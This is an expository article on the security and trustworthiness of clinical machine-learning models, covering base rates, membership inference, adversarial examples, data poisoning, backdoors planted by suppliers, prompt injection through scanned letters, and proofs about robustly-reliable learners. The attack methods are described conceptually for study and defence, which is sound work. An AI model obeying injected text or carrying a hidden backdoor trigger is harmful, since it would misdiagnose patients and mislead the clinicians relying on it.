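# Model security and the trustworthiness of machine learning predictions in medical decisions

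## What it means to trust a prediction and to secure a model

A clinical prediction model is a program that takes information about a patient, such as a scan, a heart tracing or blood results, and estimates something a doctor wants to know, such as whether the patient has a disease or how likely she is to get worse. In machine learning, developers give a training algorithm many past cases with known outcomes, and the algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the estimates fit those outcomes. Nobody writes the rule that links the input to the estimate. The developers then test the finished model on new cases, and doctors, hospitals and regulators trust such models largely because of the results.

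Tests of this kind usually assume that the scans, the training cases and the model itself are what they appear to be. Adversarial machine learning, the study of what happens when somebody tampers with them, began outside medicine. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first attacks on training data to 2006, against software that recognised computer worms, and to 2008, against spam filters. If somebody can steer a medical prediction, it deserves less trust than the model's test results suggest.

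### A screening model and its test results

Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 patients for a disease that 500 of them have. Each patient has one scan, which a model marks positive or negative. The model correctly marks 90% of sick patients positive (its sensitivity) and 90% of healthy patients negative (its specificity).

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total | Result is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
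| Model positive | 450 (true positives) | 950 (false positives) | 1,400 | 32% |
| Model negative | 50 (missed cases) | 8,550 (true negatives) | 8,600 | 99.4% |
| All patients | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 | 90% |

The model classifies 9,000 of 10,000 patients correctly, yet a patient with a positive result has only a 32% chance of being ill (450 out of 1,400). Healthy patients outnumber sick ones by 19 to 1, so the 10% of healthy patients who test positive are about twice as many as the 90% of sick patients who do. If the disease were rarer, with only 100 of the 10,000 patients ill, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 90 true positives and 990 false ones, and only about 8% of positive results would be correct.

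This is partly why Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* that high accuracy on past cases does not establish that a model is useful for diagnosis. Usefulness also depends on how common the disease is, the threshold at which the model calls a scan positive, and how much each kind of error harms the patient. Net benefit, which weighs true positives against false positives, quantifies this last factor. Usefulness depends on calibration too, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If the hospital's screen showed "90% likely" beside every positive, the model would be badly calibrated, since only 32% of those patients have the disease.

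A table like this one is credible only if the test behind it resembled the clinic. In draft guidance from January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, asks developers to show that their test patients represent the people the device is for, and to keep the test data away from the development team. The test data should generally come from different sites than the development data. Developers should also explain their reference standard, which is the best available evidence of who is ill. The agency also asks how they store the training and test data and keep both secure, which is important because anyone who can edit the stored test set can produce whatever sensitivity they like.

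### Reliability, credibility, trustworthiness and trust

Reliability is how often a model's predictions are right under stated conditions of use. The 90% figures above describe reliability. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework that NIST is now revising, uses an engineering definition that adds a period of time. Under that definition, an item must perform as required, without failure, for a given interval and under given conditions. Under both definitions, a claim of reliability must include the conditions.

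Credibility is how far a user is justified in believing a particular prediction. A doctor at the invented hospital has good reason to believe a negative result and to order another test after a positive one, although both results come from the same model with the same reliability. Her reasons can also change with what she learns about the case. Suppose she finds out that the scans wait overnight in a shared folder, where any staff account can overwrite them before the model processes them. The model's test results don't change, but she has less reason to believe the next morning's negatives, even if nobody has touched a file.

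A system is trustworthy if it has the properties that justify relying on it. NIST lists these as validity and reliability, safety, security and resilience, accountability and transparency, explainability, privacy, and fairness. It treats validity and reliability as necessary and as the basis for the others, and adds that trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristic. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (Mamun, Soumma and Ghasemzadeh, 2026) presents this list alongside the seven requirements that a European expert group drew up in 2019. Security is not a separate requirement on the European list, and the closest one is "technical robustness and safety". The system at the hospital with the open folder is untrustworthy by either list, even though its model is reliable.

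Trust is the user's attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* calls trust justified when it rests on good evidence and well-grounded when the trusted party really is trustworthy. The doctor's trust was justified but not well-grounded before she heard about the folder, when she had read the validation study and relied on the model. Her colleague ignores every flag because an earlier product embarrassed him, and he would keep ignoring them even if the hospital locked the folder.

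Many philosophers would object to saying that we trust a model, because they think we can trust only someone who can betray us, whereas a broken alarm clock merely disappoints us. Medical writers use the word more loosely. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) treats trust as a process between clinicians and software rather than a fixed attribute of the software. For clinical models, the looser sense of being ready to rely on the output is enough.

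### Integrity, availability and confidentiality

Model security is the protection of a model, its data and its outputs against deliberate interference. Security engineers usually divide it into confidentiality, integrity and availability. NIST likewise says that a system may count as secure if it can maintain all three by preventing unauthorised access and use. For "cyber devices", a US legal category, Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* adds authenticity, authorisation and secure updating.

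Availability means users have timely, reliable access to the model. An attacker can stall the model by sending it inputs that take unusually long to process, or corrupt so much of its training data that it becomes useless to everyone. Patients then wait longer, which may harm them, but the hospital is likely to notice the problem.

A breach of integrity is harder to see. Vassilev and colleagues define it as deliberate interference that makes a system produce the predictions an adversary wants. Integrity is therefore the part of security that affects whether a prediction is right. A false negative caused by an adversary looks the same on the screen as any of the other 8,600 negatives, so the doctor trusts it as much as the 99.4% figure seems to warrant.

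Confidentiality means keeping information secret, including patients' records and the model's parameters. Models are often slightly more confident about cases from their training data than about new ones. In a membership inference attack, an outsider uses that difference to work out whether a particular patient was in the training set. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, measured how well this attack works on each patient in seven datasets of medical images, heart tracings and health records. For each dataset, they trained 200 models on random subsets of the patients, then compared the confidence of models trained with a given record to that of models trained without it. Averaged over all records, the attack did little better than guessing, but for a small group of patients it succeeded almost every time. On a collection of skin images, that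 group included no patients with a small model and one in ten with a much larger model.

Learning that a patient's data was used to train a model can reveal a diagnosis. Knolle and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts how well cancer immunotherapy will work, where everyone in the training set has cancer. The attacker needs some of the patient's data to begin with. The attack generally worked less well with partial records, but some patients stayed highly exposed even when the attacker had only their age, sex, main complaints and vital signs, or a single lead of a 12-lead heart tracing. Beyond that data, the attacker needs little more than the model's answer to one ordinary query. The attack violates the privacy of patients in the training set but leaves the model unchanged, so current patients get the same predictions as before.

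A loss of confidentiality can later lead to a loss of integrity. An outsider can build a working copy of a model by querying it many times, and Vassilev and colleagues point out that this kind of theft is often a step towards stronger attacks that require knowledge of how the model works internally.

### Where someone can interfere

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered, often slightly, so that the model gives a wrong answer. At the screening hospital, the radiographer who takes the scan and sends it to the archive could have the access needed to alter it.

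Data poisoning means planting false or chosen examples in the training data to change what the model learns. A junior doctor who labels old scans for next year's retraining could do this. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in practice because it requires some control over the training process. They also describe "clean-label" poisoning, in which the attacker doesn't control the labels, so a hospital can't rule out poisoning by double-checking every label.

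An attacker could also tamper with the model file. A hospital that buys a model receives its parameters and the code that runs them. The IT administrator who installs the supplier's updates could replace either, as could somebody at the supplier months earlier. A particular concern is a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input carries a trigger known to the attacker. The model performs as expected on every scan without the trigger, so an ordinary validation study would not detect the backdoor. The attacker usually needs access twice, first to plant the behaviour during training and later to put the trigger into an input. Training a purchased general-purpose model further on local data may not remove a backdoor, and Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which backdoors survived such training.

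Language models, which produce text in response to text, give attackers another route. Many systems fetch documents, such as clinic notes, guidelines or referral letters, and place them alongside the user's question before the model answers. The model receives instructions and data in the same input, with no firm boundary between them. Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in the input that makes the model follow someone other than its user or operator. A clerk who scans outside letters into the patient record could introduce such text without ever having access to the model.

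Even when the model's answer is correct, the doctor may see a wrong one, because the result passes through other software before it reaches the screen. The engineer who maintains the link between the model and the patient record, for example, could change a positive to a negative. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the surrounding platform to ordinary cybersecurity, which is a sensible division of labour among researchers, but a missed disease harms the patient whether the attack was on the model or on the software around it.

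Hardly any radiographer or clerk would do this, but an outsider who has stolen a radiographer's password can access whatever the radiographer can.

### Threat models

A threat model is a statement of who might interfere, what they want, what they know and what they can change. One for the screening hospital might describe a clinic manager who earns a fee for every follow-up test, wants more positive results, knows only what the model returns, and can edit scans before upload. Another might describe a former engineer at the supplier who knows in detail how the model works and can alter the model file. The hospital could be well defended against the manager but have no defence against the engineer, so whether its model is secure depends on the threat model. Readers also need the threat model to interpret an attack success rate, which is the share of attempted manipulations that produce the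 answer the attacker wanted.

Researchers classify attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its training data and architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing and can typically only submit inputs and see the predictions. Gray-box attacks fall in between, for instance when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interface that ordinary users have. They justify white-box experiments as tests of the worst case, including an attacker who knows which defences are in place. A high success rate in a white-box experiment therefore indicates what a well-informed attacker could do, but it is a poor guide to how often a hospital will face one.

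Which assumptions about attackers are reasonable depends on how the model is deployed. Knolle and colleagues left out attackers with access to a model's parameters because they judged such access unrealistic when a hospital deploys its model carefully. A hospital that runs an openly published model cannot make the same assumption, since anyone can download the parameters.

### Manipulation and distribution shift

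Models also fail with nobody trying to make them fail. Distribution shift is an unintended difference between the cases a model was tested on and those it meets in use. Borra and colleagues describe a study of 5,478 prostate MRI examinations from 13 European centres, in which researchers took models developed on one manufacturer's scanners, or one scanning protocol, and tried them on another's. The AUC fell by 0.05 on average. (AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition above one without it; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

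Robustness is the degree to which predictions stay correct when inputs or training data change, whether by accident or deliberately. Much of the health literature focuses on accidental changes. Mamun and colleagues, for example, introduce robustness with a motion sensor that drops out to save power and study participants who label the same activity "typing" or "studying", or misspell the label.

Errors caused by a new scanner and errors caused by a manipulator have to be measured differently. A new scanner's errors are not aimed at particular patients and do not change in response to the hospital's corrections, so the hospital can estimate how often they occur by running the model on a few hundred of the new scans and counting the errors. A manipulator chooses the patient and the direction of the error, and may try again after a correction. The error count on ordinary scans therefore gives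 no upper bound on the errors a manipulator can cause. Researchers use a separate quantity, adversarial risk, to measure those.

Accidental changes and deliberate tampering can look the same to hospital staff. According to the National Law Review, the threats to AI-enabled devices listed in the FDA's draft guidance include manipulation that changes the underlying data distribution and so causes "model performance drift". If a screening model's sensitivity slipped from 90% to 85% one spring, the hospital could not tell from that figure alone whether a technician had changed the scanner settings or somebody had been editing files. To find out, it would need a log of who changed what, and when.

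## Why a measured error rate does not cover manipulated inputs

The screening model's 10% error rate is an average over unaltered scans, so it does not limit how many errors someone could cause by manipulating scans.

### Ordinary and adversarial risk

Write x for a patient's input, y for the correct answer and f(x) for the model's answer. A loss L scores how bad an answer is. In the simplest version, L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, describe the usual aim of training as a low value of

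ordinary risk = E[ L(f(x), y) ]

where E is the average over cases drawn from some population D. With the simple loss, this is the error rate. Against an attacker, the aim is a low value of

adversarial risk = E[ max L(f(x + δ), y) ], with the maximum over every δ in Δ.

Here δ is one change to the input and Δ is the set of changes the attacker can make, for example "shift any pixel by up to 1% of the brightness range". The formula takes the worst change in Δ for each patient, then averages over patients.

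Adversarial risk is never lower than ordinary risk, because leaving the input alone is one of the permitted changes, but it can be much higher. Suppose a model misreads 100 of 1,000 unaltered scans, and each of another 600 has some permitted change that would make the model misread it. The model's ordinary risk is 10% and its adversarial risk is 70%. A second model might misread the same 100 scans but read the other 900 correctly under every permitted change. An ordinary validation study would give both models the same score, but robust accuracy, the share of cases a model gets right whatever the permitted change, would be 30% for the first and 90% for the second.

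Somebody has to choose Δ, the set of changes an attacker can make to an input. For medical images, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, mainly consider attacks that limit the change to each pixel so that a person looking at the image would not notice. Tsipras and colleagues use similar limits but say that each field has to work out the right Δ for itself. Someone entering blood results might be able to change only three numbers, but could change each of them to any plausible value.

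If a model errs on 100 of 1,000 test patients, the usual 95% confidence interval for its error rate runs from about 8% to 12%. That interval is valid for future patients only if they and the test patients are independent draws from the same population. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) describes how new hospitals, scanners and protocols break this assumption by accident. An attacker breaks it deliberately by choosing changes to suit the patient and the model, which makes the inputs depend on the model being tested. Testing a million patients would narrow the interval for the ordinary error rate, but it would not measure how often the model errs on manipulated inputs.

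### A hundred small changes

A model that tolerates random noise may not tolerate deliberate changes of the same size, as a small risk score can show. The score has 100 inputs, each with a weight of 0.1, and their weighted sum gives the log-odds of disease. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, so a log-odds of 0 means a 50% risk, and a log-odds of z means a risk of 1/(1 + e^−z). Each input may move up or down by 0.1, which shifts the log-odds by 0.01.

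| Change to a patient with a 50% risk | Shift in log-odds | New risk |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 inputs move, in random directions | about 0.1 (one standard deviation) | about 47.5% if downwards |
| An attacker lowers 5 inputs | 0.05 | 48.8% |
| An attacker lowers all 100 inputs | 1.0 | 27% |

Random changes mostly cancel, so their sum has a standard deviation of only 0.01 × √100, or 0.1. An attacker can choose changes that all push the same way and add up to 100 × 0.01, or 1. If doctors treat patients whose risk is above 30%, this takes the patient off the treatment list, even though no input moves further than it did in the random case. The chance that random changes would all push in the attacker's direction is 1 in 2^100, or roughly 1 in 10^30, so adding noise to test cases and counting errors would not reveal the problem.

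If the weights are equal in size, the chosen shift is larger than the random one by a factor equal to the square root of the number of inputs, which is 10 for this score and 224 for a grey image of 224 by 224 pixels. The attacker only needs to know whether each weight is positive or negative. Neural networks are not linear, but according to Dong and colleagues, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that they behave linearly enough for small changes across many inputs to add up in the same way.

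In the second row of the table, an attacker who can change only five inputs barely moves the score. A short form filled in by hand is therefore less exposed to this kind of attack than a scan, provided that nobody can change any single input by a large amount.

### Why trained models have this weakness

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that training produces models that rely on so many faint signals because those signals are useful. The paper defines a feature as any function g that turns an input x into a number, and codes the two possible answers as y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is useful if y × g(x) is positive on average. It is robust if that average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each input. Training rewards only usefulness, so a model will pick up useful features that an attacker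 can reverse.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" reports an experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers altered each training photograph very slightly until an ordinary model assigned it to another, randomly chosen class, then relabelled it with that class. A person would see dogs labelled "ship" and assume the labels were wrong. Yet a model trained only on these altered photographs correctly classified 63.3% of normal ones, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a model trained on the original photographs.

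Almost nothing but the slight alteration linked each photograph to its new label, so the alteration must have carried information that is also present in photographs of real ships. A little visible information might also have helped the model, so Ilyas and colleagues ran a stricter test in which every class had a fixed wrong label and the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The new model still scored 43.7%. They also did the reverse, rebuilding the photographs to contain mainly the features that a robust model used. Ordinary training on these photographs produced a fairly robust model, which suggests that the weakness comes partly from the data.

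If this account is right, a model can score better in a validation study by relying on patterns that an attacker can exploit. A developer who raises sensitivity from 88% to 90% may have done so by using a faint pattern that predicts disease in real patients but that anyone with access to the file can reverse. The account also explains why an input altered to fool one model often fools another. Models trained on similar data tend to learn the same faint patterns, so keeping the hospital's model secret is only a partial defence.

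*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper on these results, stresses that the patterns help to predict natural cases and so are more than noise in one training set. That makes it hard to decide whether a model should use them. The paper also discusses an experiment in which people tried to guess the labels that computers would give to adversarial images. For most of the images, their guesses were correct at rates well above chance, so some of what the models use may be more visible to people than it first appears.

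Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from a model's ordinary mistakes. Add random noise to an image many times, and suppose that the model misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies. If the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, as it is for a linear model, the distance from the clean image to the nearest error is

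distance = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

where σ is the size of the noise in each pixel value, μ is the error rate in that noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹ is −2.33, so noise of size 0.1 puts the nearest error 0.23 away. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, and a typical noisy copy lies 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.54, from the original. The attacker's error is more than 20 times closer than the noise that revealed it.

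The boundaries of neural networks are not flat, so Ford and colleagues measured several networks and found that, for most test images, the distance to the nearest error was close to what the linear formula predicts. For one photograph of a panda, a network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies as a miniature poodle. The formula predicted such an error at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. They also apply a theorem that holds for any model: at least half of the noisy copies lie within the formula's distance of some error. To keep errors far from noisy images, a developer would have to bring the error rate in noise almost to zero, which is hard. A network that Ford and colleagues trained on noisy photographs classified 99.9% of them correctly, but only 77.5% of new photographs with the same noise.

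Both accounts can be true. Ilyas and colleagues say that adversarial examples may have other causes, and they cite one researcher who built some that used no predictive feature. Ford and colleagues found an exception to their own rule, a digit-reading model that resisted small changes better but did no better in noise. The question is still open. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes superposition as an explanation, in which a network stores more features than it can keep separate. Under either of the 2019 accounts, a model can score well on clean scans and still misread very slightly altered versions of them.

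### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

Developers could train models to ignore the fragile features. If those features help models make correct predictions for real patients, ignoring them should reduce accuracy, and Tsipras and colleagues prove that this loss is unavoidable in one artificial setting.

Their example can be restated with an imaginary disease that half of all patients have, and that has one strong marker and 10,000 faint ones. The strong marker gives the right answer for 95% of patients, and an attacker can't change it enough to matter. Each faint marker averages +0.03 in sick patients and −0.03 in healthy ones, with a standard deviation of 1, so it is almost useless alone. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, which puts sick patients three standard deviations above zero and healthy patients three below. A model that uses this average is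 right more than 99% of the time. If an attacker shifts each faint marker by 0.06 toward the wrong diagnosis, which is only 6% of its standard deviation, the averages for sick and healthy patients swap, and the model is wrong more than 99% of the time.

A cleverer model cannot avoid this problem. With no attacker involved, the strong marker misleads for 5% of all patients. A model with 99% accuracy is wrong about at most 1% of all patients, so it can misjudge at most a fifth of that 5%. Now the attacker reverses the faint markers. A sick patient whose strong marker is right then looks exactly like a healthy patient whose strong marker misleads, and an attacked healthy patient looks like a sick one whose strong marker misleads. The model cannot tell them apart, so every correct answer it gives to the misleading cases becomes a wrong answer for the attacked patients who resemble them. It is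 therefore right about at most a fifth of the 95% of patients whose strong marker is right, which is 19% of all patients. Including the 5% whose strong marker misleads does not raise this limit.

If the strong marker is right with probability p and the model's ordinary error rate is e, the model's accuracy under attack (its robust accuracy) is at most e × p/(1 − p). When p is 95%, a model with 96% ordinary accuracy can reach at most 76% under attack, while a model that uses only the strong marker scores 95% with or without an attacker. More training data would not remove this trade-off, because it comes from how the markers relate to the disease.

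Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) reply in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real images are not like this. In four standard image collections, they looked for the closest pairs of images from different classes, measuring distance as the largest difference in any pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. The closest pair in the CIFAR-10 training set was 0.212 apart, while attack experiments usually allow a change of 0.031. After they set aside a handful of duplicate or very noisy images, the gap was more than twice the usual attack size in all four collections.

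When classes are that far apart, assigning each new image to the nearest class is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. If the classes are at least 2r apart and the attacker can move an image by less than r, the image always stays nearer to its own class. This argument does not apply to Tsipras and colleagues' example, because its faint markers follow overlapping bell curves and its strong marker is sometimes wrong.

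The rule shows that a good classifier exists, but it does not give a practical way to find one, because it needs the distance to every possible image of a class, including images nobody has taken. Yang and colleagues found that the networks they trained still mostly lost accuracy when made more robust, and they attribute this to current training methods. Ilyas and colleagues describe tasks consistent with this explanation, in which a perfect and robust classifier exists but ordinary training produces a fragile one.

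For medicine, the argument depends on whether sick and healthy patients are separated, as photographs of dogs and ships are. Many diseases come in degrees, and a scan from the earliest stage may be indistinguishable from a healthy one. Where that happens, no classifier is perfect even without an attacker, and the theorem does not apply. It seems likely that making a classifier robust unavoidably reduces its accuracy for some diagnoses but not others, and photographs of everyday objects cannot show which. Yang and colleagues warn that curated test collections may create a false sense of security, and that small pixel changes are only a small part of what attackers could do.

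Theorists are still working out how accuracy relates to robustness. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) gives simple cases in which making a model more accurate lowers its accuracy on disturbed inputs, because its robustness starts below one half. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) traces the trade-off to shortcuts, which are correlations that hold in the training environment but fail elsewhere, and recommends using features that cause the outcome. This remedy is sensible when a hospital changes its scanners, but weaker against someone who can edit the image file, who could draw or erase the lesion itself.

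### Whether a reliable process is enough

A doctor has to decide whether a model's good record is a reason to believe its next result. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that it is, even when nobody can follow how the model reached that result. Their position, computational reliabilism, adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified when a reliable process produced it. *Grounds for trust* (2019) argues similarly that researchers may believe a computer simulation that yields trustworthy results most of the time.

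Evidence for reliability can include more than test scores. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) sets out the theory's three groups of indicators: technical robustness, which covers how people design, build and maintain the system; grounding in established science or expert assessment; and acceptance by the communities that use the system. Durán and Jongsma add that a justified belief does not by itself justify a treatment. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (2021), Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but cite this gap between belief and action as one reason to remain worried.

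If manipulation is rare, a model can misread every manipulated input with almost no change in its overall error rate. Suppose someone alters one scan in 10,000 and the model misreads every altered scan. Its error rate rises from 10% to about 10.01%. If reliability depends only on that rate, the process is almost as reliable as before, and the doctor is justified in believing the result even for a patient whose scan was altered. That conclusion is defensible as a judgment of the doctor, who had no way of knowing about the alteration, but it is of little use to a hospital deciding whether to restrict access to its scans.

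*Beyond transparency* (2025), a more recent statement of computational reliabilism, moves away from counting actual results. It defines a reliable instrument as one that would usually do well over an appropriate range of cases if they occurred. Cases that have never happened can therefore count against a model, but the difficulty is then deciding which range of cases is appropriate.

*Machine Learning and Knowledge* (Vandenburgh, 2023) offers a way to decide which cases matter. Vandenburgh thinks that reliability is too weak a basis for trust and that users must be in a position to know that an output is correct. Somebody who reads 8:14 from a stopped clock at 8:14 has a justified belief that is true only by luck. Knowledge requires safety, meaning that the belief could not easily have been wrong. His medical example is a model that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays partly from the space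 above patients' shoulders, which happened to differ between the two collections of X-rays used in training. Even when such a model is right, it might have given a different answer if the patient had stood differently. Vandenburgh argues that adversarial robustness matters for the same reason.

Safety explains why the screening hospital's open folder matters even on a night when nobody touches it. Someone could easily have tampered with its contents and caused a wrong result. Locking the folder makes that possibility remote.

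A screening test cannot be expected to provide knowledge, however. A patient with a positive result has only a 32% chance of being ill, so the doctor does not know that the patient is ill. She needs the 32% to hold for this patient, and she can apply Vandenburgh's test for beliefs to that figure by asking how easily it could have been wrong. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) offers a weaker standard that fits her case, in which a reliable process gives its user defeasible reasons, meaning reasons that new information can cancel. Learning about the open folder could cancel her reason for relying on the 32%.

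### The swapped blood sample

One objection is that adversarial risk cannot help anyone choose between tests if every useful test does badly on it. If the permitted changes include replacing one patient's input with another's, the adversarial risk of any useful yes-or-no test is close to 100%, because an attacker can always find a patient who gets the opposite result. For example, anyone can swap two tubes of blood, and even a perfect laboratory analyser will then report one patient's potassium under another's name. Doctors rightly trust blood tests despite this.

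The objection shows that a prediction cannot be required to stay correct under every conceivable change, but it does not apply to adversarial risk, which is defined only for a specified set of changes, Δ. Hospitals already make this choice for blood tests. They label tubes at the bedside, repeat tests whose results make no sense and accept the remaining risk, rather than expecting the analyser to notice a swapped sample. Scans need similar protection, because someone who can replace a whole file can defeat any model, however robust.

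A slightly altered scan differs from a swapped blood tube in ways that matter for the choice of Δ. To hide a disease by swapping tubes, an attacker needs a healthy person's blood and has to repeat the swap for every patient. An altered scan is still recognisably the patient's own, so checking the name, the anatomy or last year's images will not expose the change. A program could also alter every file in the folder overnight. Since checks built to catch swaps do not prevent these small changes, the hospital has to control who can write to the files or use a model whose answers remain reliable despite such changes.

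The model's measured error rate therefore needs a condition, such as "it misses 10% of sick patients, provided that nobody alters a scan between the scanner and the model". Whether that condition is reasonable depends on the threat model. It may be safe to assume at a hospital that signs each file as it leaves the scanner, but reckless at the hospital with the open folder. Signing files would not protect against someone who had corrupted the training data, because the model would then be wrong about scans that nobody had altered.

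## What can be proved when the training data or the supplier may be dishonest

Experiments on medical models show how well particular attacks work, whether on the training records or on the model itself. A mathematical proof can cover every attack within a stated limit, including attacks nobody has tried, but only if its assumptions hold. Researchers have proved that some individual predictions are correct however an attacker corrupted the training data within that limit. They have also proved that a dishonest supplier can plant a backdoor that no practical test will detect.

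### Predictions with a corruption level

A robustly-reliable learner is a training method that gives a prediction and a corruption level for each new patient. The prediction is guaranteed to be correct if the attacker corrupted no more than that share of the training records and if the true rule linking inputs to answers belongs to a class of rules that the developers chose in advance. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) introduced the idea. In that paper, the attacker may target a specific patient, choose which records to corrupt, and change both the inputs and the labels.

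Suppose a hospital has records of 100 patients, one for each whole-number biomarker value from 1 to 100. The records label patients with values up to 50 healthy and the rest ill. The developers assume that patients above some cut-off are ill and those below it are healthy, and that at most 5 records are corrupt. A cut-off of 50.5 matches all the records. A cut-off of 45.5 contradicts five of them (46 to 50), so it could be the true one if somebody corrupted exactly those five. A cut-off of 55.5 is possible for the same reason. Any cut-off below 45 or above 56 contradicts at least six records, so the developers can rule it out.

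A new patient with a value up to 45 is therefore healthy under every cut-off that remains possible, and one with a value of 56 or more is ill. For the ten values in between, the possible cut-offs give different answers, so there is no guarantee against five corrupt records. There may still be one against fewer:

| New patient's value | Prediction | Fewest records that the opposite answer contradicts | Corrupt records the guarantee tolerates |
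|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | healthy | 31 | 30 |
| 45 | healthy | 6 | 5 |
| 46 | healthy | 5 | 4 |
| 50 | healthy | 1 | 0 |
| 56 | ill | 6 | 5 |
| 80 | ill | 30 | 29 |

The same count works for any class of rules if the developers can always find the rule that best fits a set of records. They add 101 copies of the new patient to the 100 records, label all the copies healthy, and find the best-fitting rule, then repeat this with all the copies labeled ill. Because the copies outnumber the records, the best-fitting rule must give the new patient the label on the copies. The developers count how many of the original records each rule contradicts and predict the label with the lower count. The guarantee holds as long as the number of corrupt records is at most the higher count minus one.

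### How many patients a guarantee can cover

An attacker who stays within his budget cannot make this method give a false guarantee, but he can stop it from giving true ones. Suppose the true cut-off is 50.5 and he relabels patients 46 to 50 as ill. The labels now switch between 45 and 46, so every cut-off from 40.5 to 50.5 is possible, and a patient with a value of 43 loses her guarantee. If he instead relabelled patients 51 to 55 as healthy, a patient with a value of 58 would lose hers. Only patients with values of 40 or below, or 61 or above, keep their guarantees whatever he does with his five changes.

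Balcan and colleagues prove that no method can do better. In general, if an attacker can corrupt up to b training records, a patient's guarantee holds under every attack when all rules that differ from the true one on at most 2b training records give her the same diagnosis. For any other patient, some attack removes the guarantee.

The factor of two arises because two different truths can lead to the same corrupted records. If the true cut-off is 50.5, patients 41 to 50 are all healthy, and an attacker can relabel 46 to 50 as ill. If the true cut-off is 40.5, the same ten patients are all ill, and an attacker can relabel 41 to 45 as healthy. The hospital gets the same records either way. A patient with a value of 43 is healthy in the first case and ill in the second, so any method that guaranteed her diagnosis from those records would be wrong in one of the two cases.

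The guarantee can cover most patients when the rule is simple. Balcan and colleagues calculate the coverage for linear rules with nine inputs, assuming the cases are spread evenly through a ball. If the training set is large and 1% of it is corrupt, more than 80% of cases have a guarantee. With 100 inputs, the same formula gives a guarantee for only about a third of cases.

### Certificates of stability

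Most earlier proofs about targeted poisoning showed only that the attacker could not have changed the prediction. In a scheme by Levine and Feizi that Balcan and colleagues describe, developers split the training records into separate groups, train one model on each, and have the models vote. Suppose 50 models vote 40 to 10 that a patient is healthy. One corrupt record can affect only the model trained on its group, so an attacker would need to corrupt at least 15 records even to produce a tie.

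A patient whose "healthy" prediction has that certificate may still be ill. A program that ignores its training data and calls everybody healthy would be certified as stable against any amount of poisoning. At the screening hospital, where 9,500 of 10,000 patients are healthy, it would be right 95% of the time while missing every case of the disease. A robustly-reliable learner could not do this, because it may guarantee an answer only if every rule that is still possible gives that answer.

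The stronger promise holds only if the true rule is in the chosen class, an assumption the voting scheme does not need. In the biomarker example, this means that some cut-off must separate the sick from the healthy perfectly. In practice, the two groups' values usually overlap, and real records contain honest mistakes, which use up the corruption budget just as deliberate ones do. Balcan and colleagues extend their results to classes with no perfect rule, but the promise is weaker. An attacker can then cause a wrong answer that carries a guarantee, though only for a patient whom every low-error rule in the class would also misjudge, and an atypical patient could well be one of those.

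### Why flexible models need a further assumption

There is no guarantee if the class of rules is too flexible. Suppose the developers allow any rule, and a new patient has a biomarker value of 30.5, which none of the 100 records has. One rule classifies everyone from 51 up as ill, and another also classifies anyone with exactly 30.5 as ill. Both match all 100 records, so a robustly-reliable learner must abstain on this patient even if no record is corrupt. Large neural networks can fit almost any set of labels, so the same problem arises for the models used to read scans.

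*Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* (Blum and Saless, 2025) adds a measure of how complicated, or "unnatural", each rule is. For a single biomarker, the measure could be the number of times the diagnosis switches as the value rises. The user states how many records might be corrupt, and the method returns a prediction and a complexity limit. The prediction is correct if no more than that number of records are corrupt and the true rule is simpler than the limit.

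In the biomarker example with five corrupt records, a rule needs only one switch between healthy and ill to fit the data. A rule that calls a patient with a value of 30 ill would need three switches: to ill just below 30, back to healthy just above it, and to ill again at 51. Anyone who believes that the diagnosis switches fewer than three times can therefore trust the "healthy" prediction. For a value of 48, rules with a single switch can give either answer, so the method abstains.

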